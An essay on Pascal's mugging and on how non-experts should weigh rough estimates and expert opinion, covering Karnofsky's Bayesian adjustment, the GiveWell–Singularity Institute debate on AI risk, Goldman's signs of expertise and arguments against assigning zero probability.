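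Estimates can mislead you even if they are as likely to be too low as too high. Suppose 100 charities are equally good, and each estimate of their value has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 too high on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error. Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) treats Karnofsky's method as one of the proposed cures for this effect, although Karnofsky doesn't mention the effect by name.

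The method combines the estimate with a prior. Let m be the average value you expect from actions of this kind, and s the standard deviation of their values. Let x be the new estimate, and e the standard deviation of its error. If the prior and the error both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the probability that the true value is v is proportional to

exp(−(v − m)²/2s²) × exp(−(x − v)²/2e²).

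The first factor reflects how common such values are, and the second how probable the estimate x would be if v were the true value. Their product is another bell curve, so its average is at its peak. The slope is zero there, which means that (v − m)/s² = (x − v)/e². Solving for v gives the adjusted estimate:

v = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²).

This is an average of the prior's mean and the new estimate, each weighted by its precision, which is one divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation). Halving an estimate's standard deviation therefore gives it four times the weight.

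If the average action has a value of 0 and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the formula simplifies to x/(1 + e²).

| Estimate | Standard deviation of its error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 16 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

The first row might describe a project that researchers have tested in a careful trial, and the second a project whose value someone has estimated from guesses. The second estimate is ten times larger, but after adjustment it is only an eighth as large as the first. More evidence could change this. If 100 people independently arrived at an estimate of 20, each with an error of 10, the error of their average would be only 1 and the adjusted estimate would rise to 10. Karnofsky therefore gives more weight to conclusions that several unrelated lines of analysis support. A hundred experts who all relied on the same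 paper would add much less evidence, because they would share its mistakes.

The last row describes a mugging. Karnofsky assumes that the mugger's claim of X is so rough that the right figure could easily be 0 or 2X, so he sets the error at X. The adjusted estimate is X/(X² + 1), which shrinks as the claim grows. For a claim of a million, it is about one millionth. People who think they are being cautious often say that even if a calculation is 99.99% likely to be wrong, the remaining 0.01% is enough. Their reasoning would give the same claim an expected value of 100.

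This result depends on the error growing with the claim. If the error stayed at 10, the adjusted estimate would be X/101, and the mugger could make it as large as he liked. A larger claim ends up counting for less only if the error grows faster than the square root of the claim. That assumption is reasonable for a stranger who makes up a number, but less obvious for an expert, whose large estimate might come from a large but well-measured quantity, such as the world's population.

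### Where the prior comes from

Karnofsky doesn't recommend using the formula for real decisions, because you would have to know how much actions of this kind vary and how unreliable the estimate is. BeerAdvocate gave no formal reason for adding ten imaginary reviews, and its rankings changed dramatically when it changed that number. It isn't even clear which average to use for charities. You could compare a deworming project with other deworming projects, with health charities or with charities in general.

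David Barry, a reader of the essay, showed how much the spread in cost-effectiveness among charities matters. He started from an estimate that charities treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, save a life for $100, and assumed that this figure came from the best 5% of them. A typical one then saves a life for about $4,500 if the middle 95% differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, or about $260 if they differ by a factor of 10.

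Karnofsky uses the mathematics to defend informal habits, such as requiring more evidence when someone asks more of him. Dario Amodei, who worked out the formula for him and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, likewise thought the formula was more useful for showing that estimates mislead than for correcting them.

*Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, a later GiveWell post, goes further and argues that you should be more hesitant to act on a 50% probability that comes from shaky reasoning than on the 50% probability of a coin toss. Yudkowsky would call this ambiguity aversion. The formula doesn't support it, because the adjustment already accounts for the shakiness, but does suggest that the shaky figure, properly adjusted, might not have been 50%. You may also be able to learn more about a shaky estimate by waiting, which is a separate reason to hesitate.

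### The argument over the Institute

When Karnofsky interviewed representatives of the Singularity Institute in February 2011, he accepted that AI could threaten human survival but doubted that this team could do much about it. He asked for signs of ability that an outsider could recognise, such as commercially viable inventions and endorsements from impressive people. He also said some people had told him the project was worthwhile even with an infinitesimal chance of success, an argument he called a Pascal's mugging. The representatives agreed and said they didn't use that argument.

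For a long time Karnofsky avoided debating the Institute's technical claims, because he thought other people were better qualified. After extensive reading and many conversations, he decided that his objections were more than a layman's misunderstandings. In 2012 Karnofsky published three of them:

- The Institute hoped to design a powerful AI with goals that were safe for humanity. He put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the proof of its safety.
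- The Institute overlooked the difference between an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, and a tool like Google Maps, which suggests a route and leaves the decision to you. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.
- The Institute's theory would matter only if AI developed in a very specific way. He thought there was a better than 90% chance that it would turn out to be irrelevant.

He also complained that the Institute had few impressive endorsements and rarely tested its abilities against anything outside itself. Its director, Luke Muehlhauser, generally agreed that these complaints were either correct or had not been answered by the Institute in clear writing. The second objection looks weaker now that AI companies routinely build agents, so the sceptic's own judgments need adjusting too.

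Defenders of the Institute replied that charities that try to prevent human extinction can still be a good choice after rough estimates are adjusted. An expert's estimate may already include a sceptical prior, and a listener who then adjusts it again counts the same doubts twice. They also argued that Karnofsky's example works only because its prior almost rules out extraordinary projects. Under a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations above average is about 5 × 10²¹ times less probable than an average one. Yet vaccinations in poor countries can save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical efforts in rich ones, and a normal prior would have made differences that large almost impossible.

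The defenders also cited an estimate that research on AI risk saves eight lives per dollar. If foreign aid saves one life for every $1,000, the research is the better choice unless the estimate has less than a 1 in 8,000 chance of being right. The defenders considered such a low probability extreme. But this is the kind of estimate that Karnofsky distrusts, and if someone reached it by multiplying several optimistic guesses, 1 in 8,000 might not be too low.

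Karnofsky conceded the main point, saying he had never believed otherwise. His adjustment allows support for charities that try to prevent extinction, unless they rely on the size of the stakes and have no good argument for their own effectiveness. In his 2012 criticism he had already called preventing such catastrophes a promising cause, and on GiveWell's blog he regretted that many people laughed off discussion of AI's risks. He also explained that his prior was about how much better one action is than another. Helping people today might have small effects on the distant future too, so a project aimed at the future may be less exceptional than it looks.

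### Long tails

The philosopher Toby Ord and Karnofsky disagreed about the shape of the prior. Ord commented on GiveWell's post that he agreed with adjusting estimates but thought a normal or log-normal prior was wrong for the mugging. Karnofsky thought these priors were more reasonable approximations than Ord did, and that most of his own argument didn't depend on them. *On Priors*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, names the log-normal and the Pareto distribution as the two most reasonable candidates for how much good different projects do. Both have long tails, so probability falls much more slowly than on a bell curve as values get more extreme.

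With a log-normal prior, the logarithm of a project's value follows a bell curve, so you can apply Karnofsky's formula to logarithms. If a typical project has a value of 1, and the prior and the error have the same spread on this scale, you move every estimate halfway back towards 1, measured in factors of ten. An estimate of 100 becomes 10, a million becomes 1,000, and a trillion becomes a million. The expected value is higher than these figures by a fixed factor. Larger claims now always count for more, so the mugger can win by naming a bigger number. To stop him, you have to assume that a claim of a trillion is likely to be wrong by many more factors of ten than a claim of 100, which is probably true if somebody made the number up.

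A Pareto distribution has an even longer tail. Suppose every project saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, one in 1,000 saves at least 1,000, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 would raise the probability that a project is of the last kind from one in a million to about 1%, which is enough for its expected value to match that of a project certain to save 1,000. Defenders of the Institute pointed out that we often have evidence this strong. If you meet a friend by chance in a foreign city, the prior odds against it being her may be billions to one, yet you're soon sure that it is. But you have recognised her many times before and know how rarely you get it wrong, whereas a non-expert who finds an argument about AI convincing has no such record.

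Errors can have long tails too. The estimate of 20 in the table's third row barely shrinks, because errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 are practically never as large as 20. In real analyses, one false assumption can cause an error that large. Suppose one project in 1,000 is worth 100, the rest are worth nothing, and an analyst always recognises the valuable ones. If she also values one in ten worthless projects at 100, a project she values at 100 has only a 1% chance of being worth that much. If she makes that mistake with only one worthless project in 100,000, the chance is 99%.

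Karnofsky's formula therefore doesn't always hold when values or errors have long tails. His broader point still stands, because how far a surprising report should move you depends on how often such reports turn out to be false, which a non-expert usually doesn't know.

### When a convincing argument is no evidence

In Slate Star Codex's *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes learning how often arguments misled him. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and thought Velikovsky was obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals just as convincing, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He got out of this cycle by reading other cranks, whose theories all seemed practically proven but contradicted each other. One traced the story of Noah's Flood to the loss of Atlantis, and another to a shift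 in the Earth's orbit.

Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. If false arguments convince you as often as true ones, finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1, and you should keep your prior. If you are only slightly better than that at telling them apart, you should update only slightly. For example, if experts' arguments convince you 90% of the time when their conclusion is true and 80% when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.125, and a convincing argument should raise a prior of 1% only to about 1.12%.

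This is a better explanation of the 2010 donor's unease than ambiguity aversion. The donor had believed many things that made sense and turned out to be wrong, and asked whether to believe Yudkowsky in the same way. The same reasoning also bears on a story the Institute told Karnofsky in their interview. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days around San Francisco looking for a good rebuttal of the Institute's ideas, found none and became a donor. His failure to find one is some evidence for the ideas, since an obvious mistake would probably have come to light. But Karnofsky observed that the people best placed to answer the Institute might be ignoring it.

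Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, but not in fields that he knows little about and where arguments are notoriously deceptive. In ancient history, for example, he accepts what professors believe. His prior therefore already includes a judgment about whom to trust. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has proposed several signs of expertise that can guide this judgment. Someone who keeps whatever prior she has may just be keeping the prejudices she grew up with. Alexander notes that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work.

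### When the warning is true

Refusing to be persuaded by arguments you can't check protects you well against cranks, because false theories far outnumber true ones and many cranks argue well. But it also makes you ignore a true warning when your only evidence for it is an argument you can't check.

Some true warnings come with better evidence, which non-experts can check. An asteroid impact like the one that killed the dinosaurs happens roughly once in 100 million years, or about one chance in a million per century. Most people can't calculate an asteroid's orbit, but they can see that astronomers predict eclipses to the minute. A sceptical non-expert could therefore have supported the surveys that ruled out such an impact in the near future, which cost about $100 million. Nobody has a comparable record of predicting what superhuman AI will do, and published probabilities of disaster vary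 widely.

The proof sceptics ask for can also be harder to supply if the warning is true. When Karnofsky asked for commercial inventions, the Institute answered that publishing advances in AI might bring the danger closer. He suggested seemingly harmless areas such as language translation. Researchers at Google later developed the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, while working on translation, so the Institute's worry was more reasonable than it may have seemed.

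The LessWrong post *Should we discount extraordinary implications?* defends a stronger rule. Before accepting claims with extraordinary consequences, we should sometimes demand a particular proof, and discount those consequences if the proof isn't available, even when our theories support them. The rule is meant to prevent the harm we could do by acting on a mistake. That makes sense if the claim would have us do something drastic, but not if it calls for a minor precaution. Karnofsky asks for more evidence when someone asks more of him, which fits both cases better.

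Even if you barely move from your prior, you may still have a good reason to act. If you already thought a catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening, you still think so after ignoring the argument, and people insure against much smaller risks. To dismiss the warning altogether, you need a very low prior, and being unable to check the argument doesn't give you one.

Alexander admits that somebody has to take strange ideas seriously. People who never learn to distrust arguments are more likely to become homeopaths or terrorists, but he thinks only they can discover that something basic is wrong and persuade others to consider it. Everyone else can wait while they argue it out. A non-expert who decided in 2010 to wait until more specialists shared the Institute's concern would since have heard warnings from people like Irving, who had worked at leading AI companies and for the British government.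 Their concern doesn't prove that the Institute was right or that its early donors achieved anything, but it shows that a sceptic can change her mind without judging the arguments herself. But she would have changed it years later than the donors, and if Irving is right that the main disputes will stay open until it is too late to change course, she has to decide before the specialists agree.

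## The view that non-experts should rely on experts

People who wait for specialists to agree are already relying on them, as Alexander does when he accepts what professors believe about ancient history. Some philosophers argue that, on most subjects, believing experts whose reasoning you can't check is more rational than trying to work out the answer yourself.

### Why nobody can check everything

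In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believes without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could investigate any one of them, but life is too short to investigate them all. He may never be able to understand some of the evidence, since he struggled with first-year calculus and suspects he could never follow the mathematics behind relativity.

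He argues that his beliefs can still be rational because you can have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons. If a cancer researcher tells you that the drug laetrile doesn't cure cancer, you may know nothing about the trials, but you can find out whether she has studied the subject properly. If only people who held the evidence themselves could believe something rationally, the members of a society would become less rational as it discovered more, because each would hold a smaller share of the relevant evidence.

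Kant made thinking for yourself a basic rule for avoiding error. Hardwig replies that you can follow this rule on a few subjects, but that following it on every subject would leave you with crude and untested beliefs. A patient who reads about her symptoms and diagnoses herself is more likely than her doctor to get the diagnosis wrong. She can ask other doctors whether hers is any good, but then she is relying on more experts.

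Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. The team spent about 50 person-years on the equipment and perhaps another 50 on collecting the data, and one of the five groups that analysed the data spent about 60 more. Many contributors to such a paper couldn't explain how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. If nobody can know something on another person's word, then none of the 99 knew what their own experiment had found, though Hardwig allows that the group as a whole might have known it.

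Hardwig concludes that a non-expert may raise objections but should let the experts decide whether they are good ones, even if they still seem good to her. She can refuse to defer if she has reason to think that an expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to her than to another expert, who can test the argument directly. When the best experts disagree, Hardwig thinks she must either suspend belief or choose on a basis that she admits isn't rational. This is a large concession for claims about catastrophes, because experts often disagree about those.

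### Five signs of a trustworthy expert

Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful about cases where experts disagree, such as when one doctor tells you to have an operation and another tells you not to. He argues that even if you don't share either doctor's reasons, you can have reasons to think that one doctor's reasons are better. He describes five sources of evidence that a non-expert might use.

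You can start by listening to the experts argue. You may be unable to judge what a scan shows, but you can notice when one doctor answers each of the other's points while her own go unanswered. Goldman takes this as a sign that she knows more, though not as proof that she is right. The sign needs care, because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can sound better informed than they are.

You can also ask how many other doctors agree with each of the two, and how competent they consider each one. Qualifications are a formal version of such appraisals. An examining body certifies people who have mastered the methods and facts it considers fundamental, so a certificate is worth little if the field is unsound.

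You can also ask what each doctor stands to gain, since a surgeon may earn more if you have the operation. Goldman cites a comparison of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of studies with drug-company sponsors. Praise for a drug is weaker evidence when its maker paid for the study, though these figures don't prove that anyone lied, because companies might choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. A bias that runs through a whole field is harder to notice, because the experts you would ask about it share it.

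The last source is the doctors' track records, which Goldman thinks may be the best evidence of all. Judging a record seems to take expertise, since you have to know which past answers were right, but Goldman points out that non-experts can often find this out later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see. Similarly, you can tell whether a doctor's patients recover faster than untreated people, even if you can't tell which of tens of thousands of medicines will cure you. Once you have found some experts this way, you can give some trust to the people they train and recommend. However, a good record is most useful for questions like those in the record, so a surgeon's success with hip operations is little evidence that she can forecast epidemics.

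### When a second opinion adds nothing

Counting the experts on each side can mislead you if they aren't independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that you have an illness. Your doctor diagnoses it in 80% of the patients who have it and 20% of those who don't, so her diagnosis has a likelihood ratio of 4. It raises the odds that you have the illness from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. A second doctor then agrees. The table shows how much his agreement should change that probability.

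| How the second doctor decides | Chance he agrees with her if you are ill | Chance he agrees with her if you are well | Your probability after both diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examines you without knowing her opinion | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| Reads her notes and checks part of her reasoning | 90% | 45% | 47% |
| Always copies her | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| Copies her four times in ten, whatever your condition | 40% | 40% | 31% |

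Goldman proves more generally that if someone is just as likely to agree with an expert when she is wrong as when she is right, his agreement is no further evidence that she is right. If a thousand people copied the first doctor, your estimate would still be 31%. Goldman compares people who copy an expert to the followers of a guru, who are exactly as reliable as the guru because they believe whatever he does. Agreement among scientists is usually further evidence, because they criticise each other's work. But a shared source can mislead many of them at once, so the agreement of a few independent experts can be stronger evidence than that of a larger group that isn't independent.

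*When experts disagree* (2006) denies that this principle holds in general, and the philosopher Jennifer Lackey has described apparent counterexamples. In *Belief Dependence*, Zach Barnett illustrates her objection with a student who copies a classmate's answer in a logic exam. If he first considered whether she was good at logic, his copying is some evidence that she is. Barnett accepts this but keeps a version of the principle, on which agreement adds no evidence if you could have predicted it with certainty. A student who considered his classmate's ability might have refused to copy, so you couldn't have been certain he would agree.

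His version also covers people who have never influenced each other. He imagines that millions of people judge the sex of chicks by how they strut, while one woman judges it by how they move their heads. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say a chick is male and the woman says it is female, you should be about equally confident in each answer. Once you know what one of the millions thinks, you know what they all think, so they count as a single opinion. The same could be true of a field in which everyone uses the same model of some danger, even if each member ran it separately.

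### One vote for your own opinion

Once you have found the right experts, you still have to decide how much weight to give your own opinion. *In defence of epistemic modesty* (Gregory Lewis, 2017) argues that you should give it no more weight than the opinion of one other person who is equally well placed to judge, and almost none compared with the opinions of real experts. If they have an atomic clock and you have a sundial, you shouldn't average the two readings.

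His argument begins with Adam and Beatrice, who are equally good at identifying trees and have told each other everything they noticed about one. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An outsider who knew only this would have no reason to favour either of them, and over thousands of such trees he would do best by choosing 60%. Adam knows that he is no more reliable than Beatrice, so he should choose 60% too. His 80% already takes into account what he noticed about the leaves, so he would be counting that evidence twice if he gave his own opinion extra weight.

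Lewis uses the same reasoning against people who think they have refuted a whole profession. A student who has just learned why a minimum wage should destroy jobs may wonder how any economist can support one. But economists know that argument, so those who aren't persuaded probably know something that the student doesn't. Even if she shows that the experts are biased, she must also explain why she would do better. This is also a good reply to Moti Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, which cites evidence that experts are open to much the same cognitive biases as everyone else. If that is true, non-experts have a reason to be less confident in the experts, but not to be more confident in themselves.

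Averaging works less well when people have different evidence. In *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians* (2025), Babic, Gaba and colleagues argue that we should combine people's evidence instead of their probabilities. To adapt their example, suppose Ahmed has seen a coin land heads 30 times in 100 tosses, and Beatrice has seen it land heads 7 times in 10. The average of their estimates is 50%, but if they saw different tosses, the combined evidence suggests about 34%. If Beatrice's ten tosses were among Ahmed's hundred, it suggests 30%. For the independent doctors in the table, each diagnosis alone would justify a probability of 31%, so the average is also 31%, but together the diagnoses justify 64%.

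Modesty can also distort the evidence that other people rely on. Suppose Adam thinks a claim is 80% likely, while Beatrice and Charlie each privately think it is 40% likely. Beatrice defers partly to Adam and announces 60%. If Charlie then asks for everyone's opinion and includes his own, he gets an average of 60% instead of 53%, because Adam has influenced two of the three numbers. Lewis therefore recommends that people keep two probabilities: one based on their own judgment, to tell others, and one that also takes other people's judgments into account, to use themselves. This also answers the worry that nobody would discover anything if everyone deferred, since a scientist can spend years on an unpopular theory while admitting that it is probably wrong.

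The hardest step is choosing whom to defer to. Lewis imagines someone in the early 1940s asking whether vastly more powerful explosives were coming. Experts on explosives would mostly have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. He suggests checking whether members of one group changed their minds after talking to the other, or whether someone with access to both, such as the US government, took a side. In another example, most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion believe in God. The specialists might know the arguments better, or believers might be more likely to choose the subject. A similar doubt applies to people who choose to study AI risk. Lewis admits that settling such questions requires much of the thinking that deferring to experts was supposed to avoid.

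### Can a non-expert read the signs?

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks that Goldman's five signs are the right ones but that non-experts can't use them reliably when they most need to. His main example is climate change, where lobbyists have worked hard to imitate every sign:

- A well-prepared lobbyist can win a debate against a real climate scientist who is a poor debater.
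- Sceptics can't match the number of scientists who accept climate change, so they call the agreement "groupthink." Every scientist relies on colleagues, as Hardwig's physicists did, and only someone who knows the field can tell whether they rely on each other too much.
- Some sceptics have superb credentials. Frederick Seitz, who sided with them, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences.
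- Oil money looks like an obvious source of bias, but climate scientists need grants, and it takes some knowledge of how science works to see why that is less corrupting.
- Sceptics claim that the temperature record, which could show whose predictions came true, is itself the result of manipulation.

Levy compares the non-expert to a physicist who pronounces on epidemiology. Philosophers call this "epistemic trespassing" and distrust it because skill in one field often doesn't carry over to another. If experts are unreliable when they judge disputes outside their own fields, people with no relevant expertise are unlikely to do better. He argues that signs of expertise only extend trust you already have. You believe a scientist because you trust the university that employs her, and a climate sceptic believes someone else because he trusts a different institution. Both may check credentials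 equally carefully, so telling the sceptic to check them again won't help.

This is a strong argument about disputes that persist, but Levy admits that people can also use the signs to settle many questions before a dispute develops. For example, they can choose between two mechanics by seeing whose repairs last. Non-experts should therefore expect the signs to help them spot obvious frauds, but to be of little help in a long dispute between qualified people. Warnings of unprecedented catastrophe, which have no track record behind them, are likely to lead to such disputes.

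Levy would rather improve how people get information than teach them to judge experts. When people began to move freely between cities, buyers could no longer rely on a seller's personal reputation, so governments and trade associations developed other ways to guarantee quality. He wants similar arrangements for information, so that reliable news sources reach more people and real experts are easier to find than charlatans. This could do more good than any list of signs for recognizing experts. But somebody has to decide which sources are reliable, and he acknowledges that governments or companies with that power would be tempted to abuse it. The approach also doesn't help a person who has to decide this week whether to believe a warning.

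### The mugger and the lone specialist

The mugger fails all five of Goldman's tests. He wins his argument with Pascal about the arithmetic, but he gives no argument that he has magic powers. No other Operator of the Seventh Dimension supports his story, and an accomplice's support would add no evidence, because the accomplice would give it whether or not the story was true. No institution has examined his powers. He wants the wallet, so he has a motive to lie. He has no record of keeping such promises. Even if he came back with double the money several times, he would only have shown that he can make small repayments, which a swindler could also afford.

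Pascal therefore has no reason to believe the mugger on his word. But this doesn't tell him what probability to give the story, and the 1 in 10 quadrillion he chose was enough to make him hand over his wallet. Deferring to real experts wouldn't necessarily produce a smaller number. Lewis follows the scientific consensus that extrasensory perception doesn't exist, yet still gives its existence a probability of about one in a million, partly because a few reasonable people believe in it. The case for relying on experts explains why the mugger isn't one, but Pascal needs some other reason to ignore the remaining chance that the story is true.

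A lone specialist is harder to dismiss. Suppose a respected virologist says that a common laboratory procedure has a 10% chance of causing a pandemic that would kill a billion people. Ninety-nine colleagues put the chance at one in a million. She is highly qualified, she correctly predicted two earlier outbreaks, and her critics have left some of her arguments unanswered. She could lose her funding for speaking out, but the publicity could also help her sell her book.

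Each sign in her favour has another possible explanation. Her two successes may be the ones people remember out of many predictions, and natural outbreaks are a different subject from laboratory accidents. Her critics may not have replied because they thought her arguments too weak to answer. Lewis would say that powerful new evidence should persuade her colleagues once they have seen it, and that if hers doesn't, she should be less sure of it. But the ninety-nine may all be relying on one old safety review. In that case they are like the people who judge chicks by their strut, and the real disagreement is between her and whoever wrote the review.

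A modest non-expert might try to avoid these questions by averaging all hundred opinions. The ordinary average is about 0.1%, for an expected loss of a million lives, nearly all of it due to her estimate. Some philosophers prefer a geometric average, which multiplies the hundred probabilities together and takes the hundredth root. The result is about 1.1 in a million, for an expected loss of about 1,100 lives. The two methods give similar results when experts roughly agree, but here they differ by a factor of almost 900. With the ordinary average, one sufficiently alarmed expert can dominate the result however many colleagues disagree, much as the mugger can by naming a larger number. The geometric average largely removes that problem, but it would also give her warning very little weight if she were right.

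A non-expert with some influence over the decision can wait before choosing between the averages. She can ask that a few virologists who have never relied on the old review examine the procedure, and that laboratories stop using it in the meantime if this would cause little disruption. If these reviewers work separately, their opinions could be better evidence than those of the ninety-nine.

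## Does a probability above zero rule out dismissing a claim?

However little Pascal trusts the mugger, he can't say that the story is impossible, and a non-expert can't say that the lone virologist is certainly wrong. It is tempting to think that this admission obliges them to act if enough is at stake. The reasoning has four steps:

1. The claim could be true, so you may not give it a probability of zero.
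2. Its probability is therefore some positive number, p.
3. Whatever acting would cost you, there is a stake so large that p times the stake is greater than the cost.
4. If the speaker names a stake that large, you should act.

Bounded utility and probability discounting stop this argument by changing how you decide. But the argument has a gap even if you keep the expected-value rule.

### Why not say zero?

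No evidence can raise a probability of zero, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. In *Pascal's Muggle*, the mugger offers to rearrange the planets and wait for the observatories to confirm it. A listener who started at zero would have to disregard that confirmation.

This is a good reason to avoid assigning zero to any claim that evidence could support, but it doesn't determine how far above zero the probability should be. Probabilities of 1 in 10 quadrillion and 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ both satisfy the rule.

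### Who names a number first

The argument has a gap between steps 2 and 4. In step 2, p is the probability of one particular claim. Step 4 applies the same p to a larger promise, which is a different claim and may be less probable. The probabilities of larger and larger promises could all be above zero and still eventually fall below any positive number you choose, as the fractions 1/10, 1/100, 1/1,000 and so on do.

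Bostrom's Pascal sets a minimum probability himself when he gives "any promise" a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion before the mugger makes one. Peter Baumann's *Counting on numbers* (2009) compares this to a game in which one player names a number n, the other then names a number m, and the second player wins if m divided by n is more than 1. Few people would play if they had to go first.

Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, rewrite the dialogue so that Pascal refuses to go first. He offers a formula instead, in which the probability of receiving x days of bliss is

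1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)).

A promise of 1,000 quadrillion days now has an expected value of about a millionth of a day, and promising more days doesn't help the mugger. Pascal can keep his wallet even though he gives every promise a probability above zero.

The mugger could answer that he asked about only one claim, namely that he has unlimited power and will keep his word. In a 2010 forum discussion of this question, *Pascal’s Mugging as an epistemic problem*, one participant imagined that Pascal gives "any promise" a probability of 1 in 10³⁰ and the mugger then promises an easy card trick. Pascal should now expect him to succeed about 80% of the time, so the earlier number needs revising once the promise is known. Others replied that any fixed chance of unlimited power restores a minimum probability for every promise, because someone with unlimited power could keep any of them.

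The reply is correct that if Pascal's probabilities shrink towards zero as the amounts grow, he has to give unlimited power a probability of exactly zero. One participant accepted this and said the example shows that zero is sometimes the right answer. This drawback is smaller than it sounds, because no finite amount of evidence could show that the mugger's power was unlimited instead of merely enormous, so Pascal could still learn from every promise the mugger kept.

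Pascal can also start with a probability of 1 in 10 quadrillion that the mugger has unlimited power, then lower it when he hears the amount offered. Suppose one liar in ten would promise 1,000 quadrillion days, because a smaller number wouldn't persuade Pascal, but only one genuine Operator in 10,000 would. Hearing the amount then has a likelihood ratio of 1/1,000. Pascal's probability falls to 1 in 10¹⁹, and the expected value of the offer falls from 100 days to a tenth of a day. If the mugger raises his offer again, the ratio has to fall about as fast as the promise grows to keep the expected value low. The leverage penalty is one attempt to explain why it would. Whether it does depends on evidence, and can't be settled just by noting that the probability is above zero.

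Waiting to hear the amount doesn't let Pascal dismiss the mugger either. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal guesses that the mugger has a 1 in 2ˣ chance of promising x days, which makes the deal nearly worthless. The mugger then introduces his Boss, who says that whenever he would promise x days, 2ˣ silent colleagues are promising the same. For large x, each possible promise now adds almost a millionth of a day to the expected value, and there are infinitely many possible promises, so the total is infinite. Pascal thinks her story has a 1 in 1,000 quadrillion chance of being true, but dividing an infinite total by 1,000 quadrillion still leaves it infinite.

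Pascal can switch to a formula whose probabilities fall faster, but the mugger points out that he is then choosing his probabilities to get the answer he wants. This is a fair criticism of the formula, but it does less damage to Pascal's refusal, because he had never considered the Boss before and had to revise something.

### What a stranger's word is worth

When Pascal asks why he should believe the mugger, the mugger says that his word must count for at least a little. Often a person's word counts for a great deal. Mark Xu argues in *Strong evidence is common* that someone telling you he can juggle is massive evidence that he can. The blog post *On Evidence* discusses another example, Xu's own name. Perhaps one person in a million has that name, yet when he introduces himself you might accept odds of 20 to 1 that he is telling the truth, which would give his word a likelihood ratio of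 20 million.

The ratio is so high because a liar could have chosen from a million other names. *On Evidence* suggests that strangers lie about their names more often than Xu assumes, but even if one in five lied, you should still be about 80% sure of the name you heard. People who invent stories to get a wallet cannot choose so freely, because they all need a story that makes handing it over seem worthwhile.

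The table compares Xu with a mugger and an expert. The mugger's and expert's figures are invented, except Pascal's prior of 1 in a quadrillion for the magic powers.

| What you hear | Chance of hearing it if it is true | Chance of hearing it if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Prior | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger says his name is Mark Xu | Nearly 1 | 1 in 20 million | 20 million | 1 in a million | 95% |
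| An engineer warns that a dam has a dangerous crack | 80% | 2% | 40 | 1 in 1,000 | 4% |
| A stranger claims magic powers and asks for your wallet | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | 0.1 | 1 in a quadrillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

The mugger's ratio is below 1, so his speech makes it less probable that he has the powers he claims. Hiller and Hasan argue that the speech should lower the probability, because someone who could hand out quadrillions of days of bliss would have little need for a wallet, whereas a thief without powers has an obvious reason to want one. Even if a genuine Operator were certain to make the speech, which is more likely than the table assumes, the ratio could be no higher than a million, because one ordinary stranger in a million would make it too.

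The engineer's warning is stronger evidence because she would rarely give it about a sound dam. She has inspected the concrete, other engineers can inspect it after her, and a false alarm would damage her career. If engineers gave such warnings for 40% of sound dams, the ratio would fall to 2 and the probability of a dangerous crack to about 0.2%, even though her qualifications would be the same.

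None of this makes the probability of the mugger's claim zero. If the ratio were 0.01 instead of 0.1, Pascal would give the claim a probability of 1 in 100 quadrillion, and the expected value of 1,000 quadrillion days would still be ten times the value of the wallet.

### Rewards for refusing

Hiller and Hasan build their solution on the point that if a small probability of a reward for paying counts, so does a small probability of a reward for refusing. In their example, a stranger asks Pascal to imagine that another figure in the alley gives him 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing the mugger. The mugger calls this outlandish, but he has already insisted that outlandish things have probabilities above zero.

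One reply to the mugger holds that for every unlikely reward for paying, there is an equally unlikely and equally large reward for refusing, so the two cancel and Pascal can ignore both. On this view, the mugger succeeds by drawing attention only to the rewards for paying. The argument is like the reply to Pascal's wager that appeals to rival gods, and it lets Pascal keep maximising expected value without a ceiling on utility or a threshold for probability.

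But finite stakes cancel only if the probabilities match exactly, as Yudkowsky pointed out about the original mugging. Suppose the chance of a vast reward is 1.01 in 10 quadrillion if Pascal pays and 1 in 10 quadrillion if he refuses. The difference is only 1 in 10¹⁸, but if the reward is 10²⁰ days, paying adds 100 days in expectation. Even if the two chances were equal beforehand, Yudkowsky argues, they would become unequal once the mugger said he would "save" people, because he might be slightly more likely to say so if he meant it.

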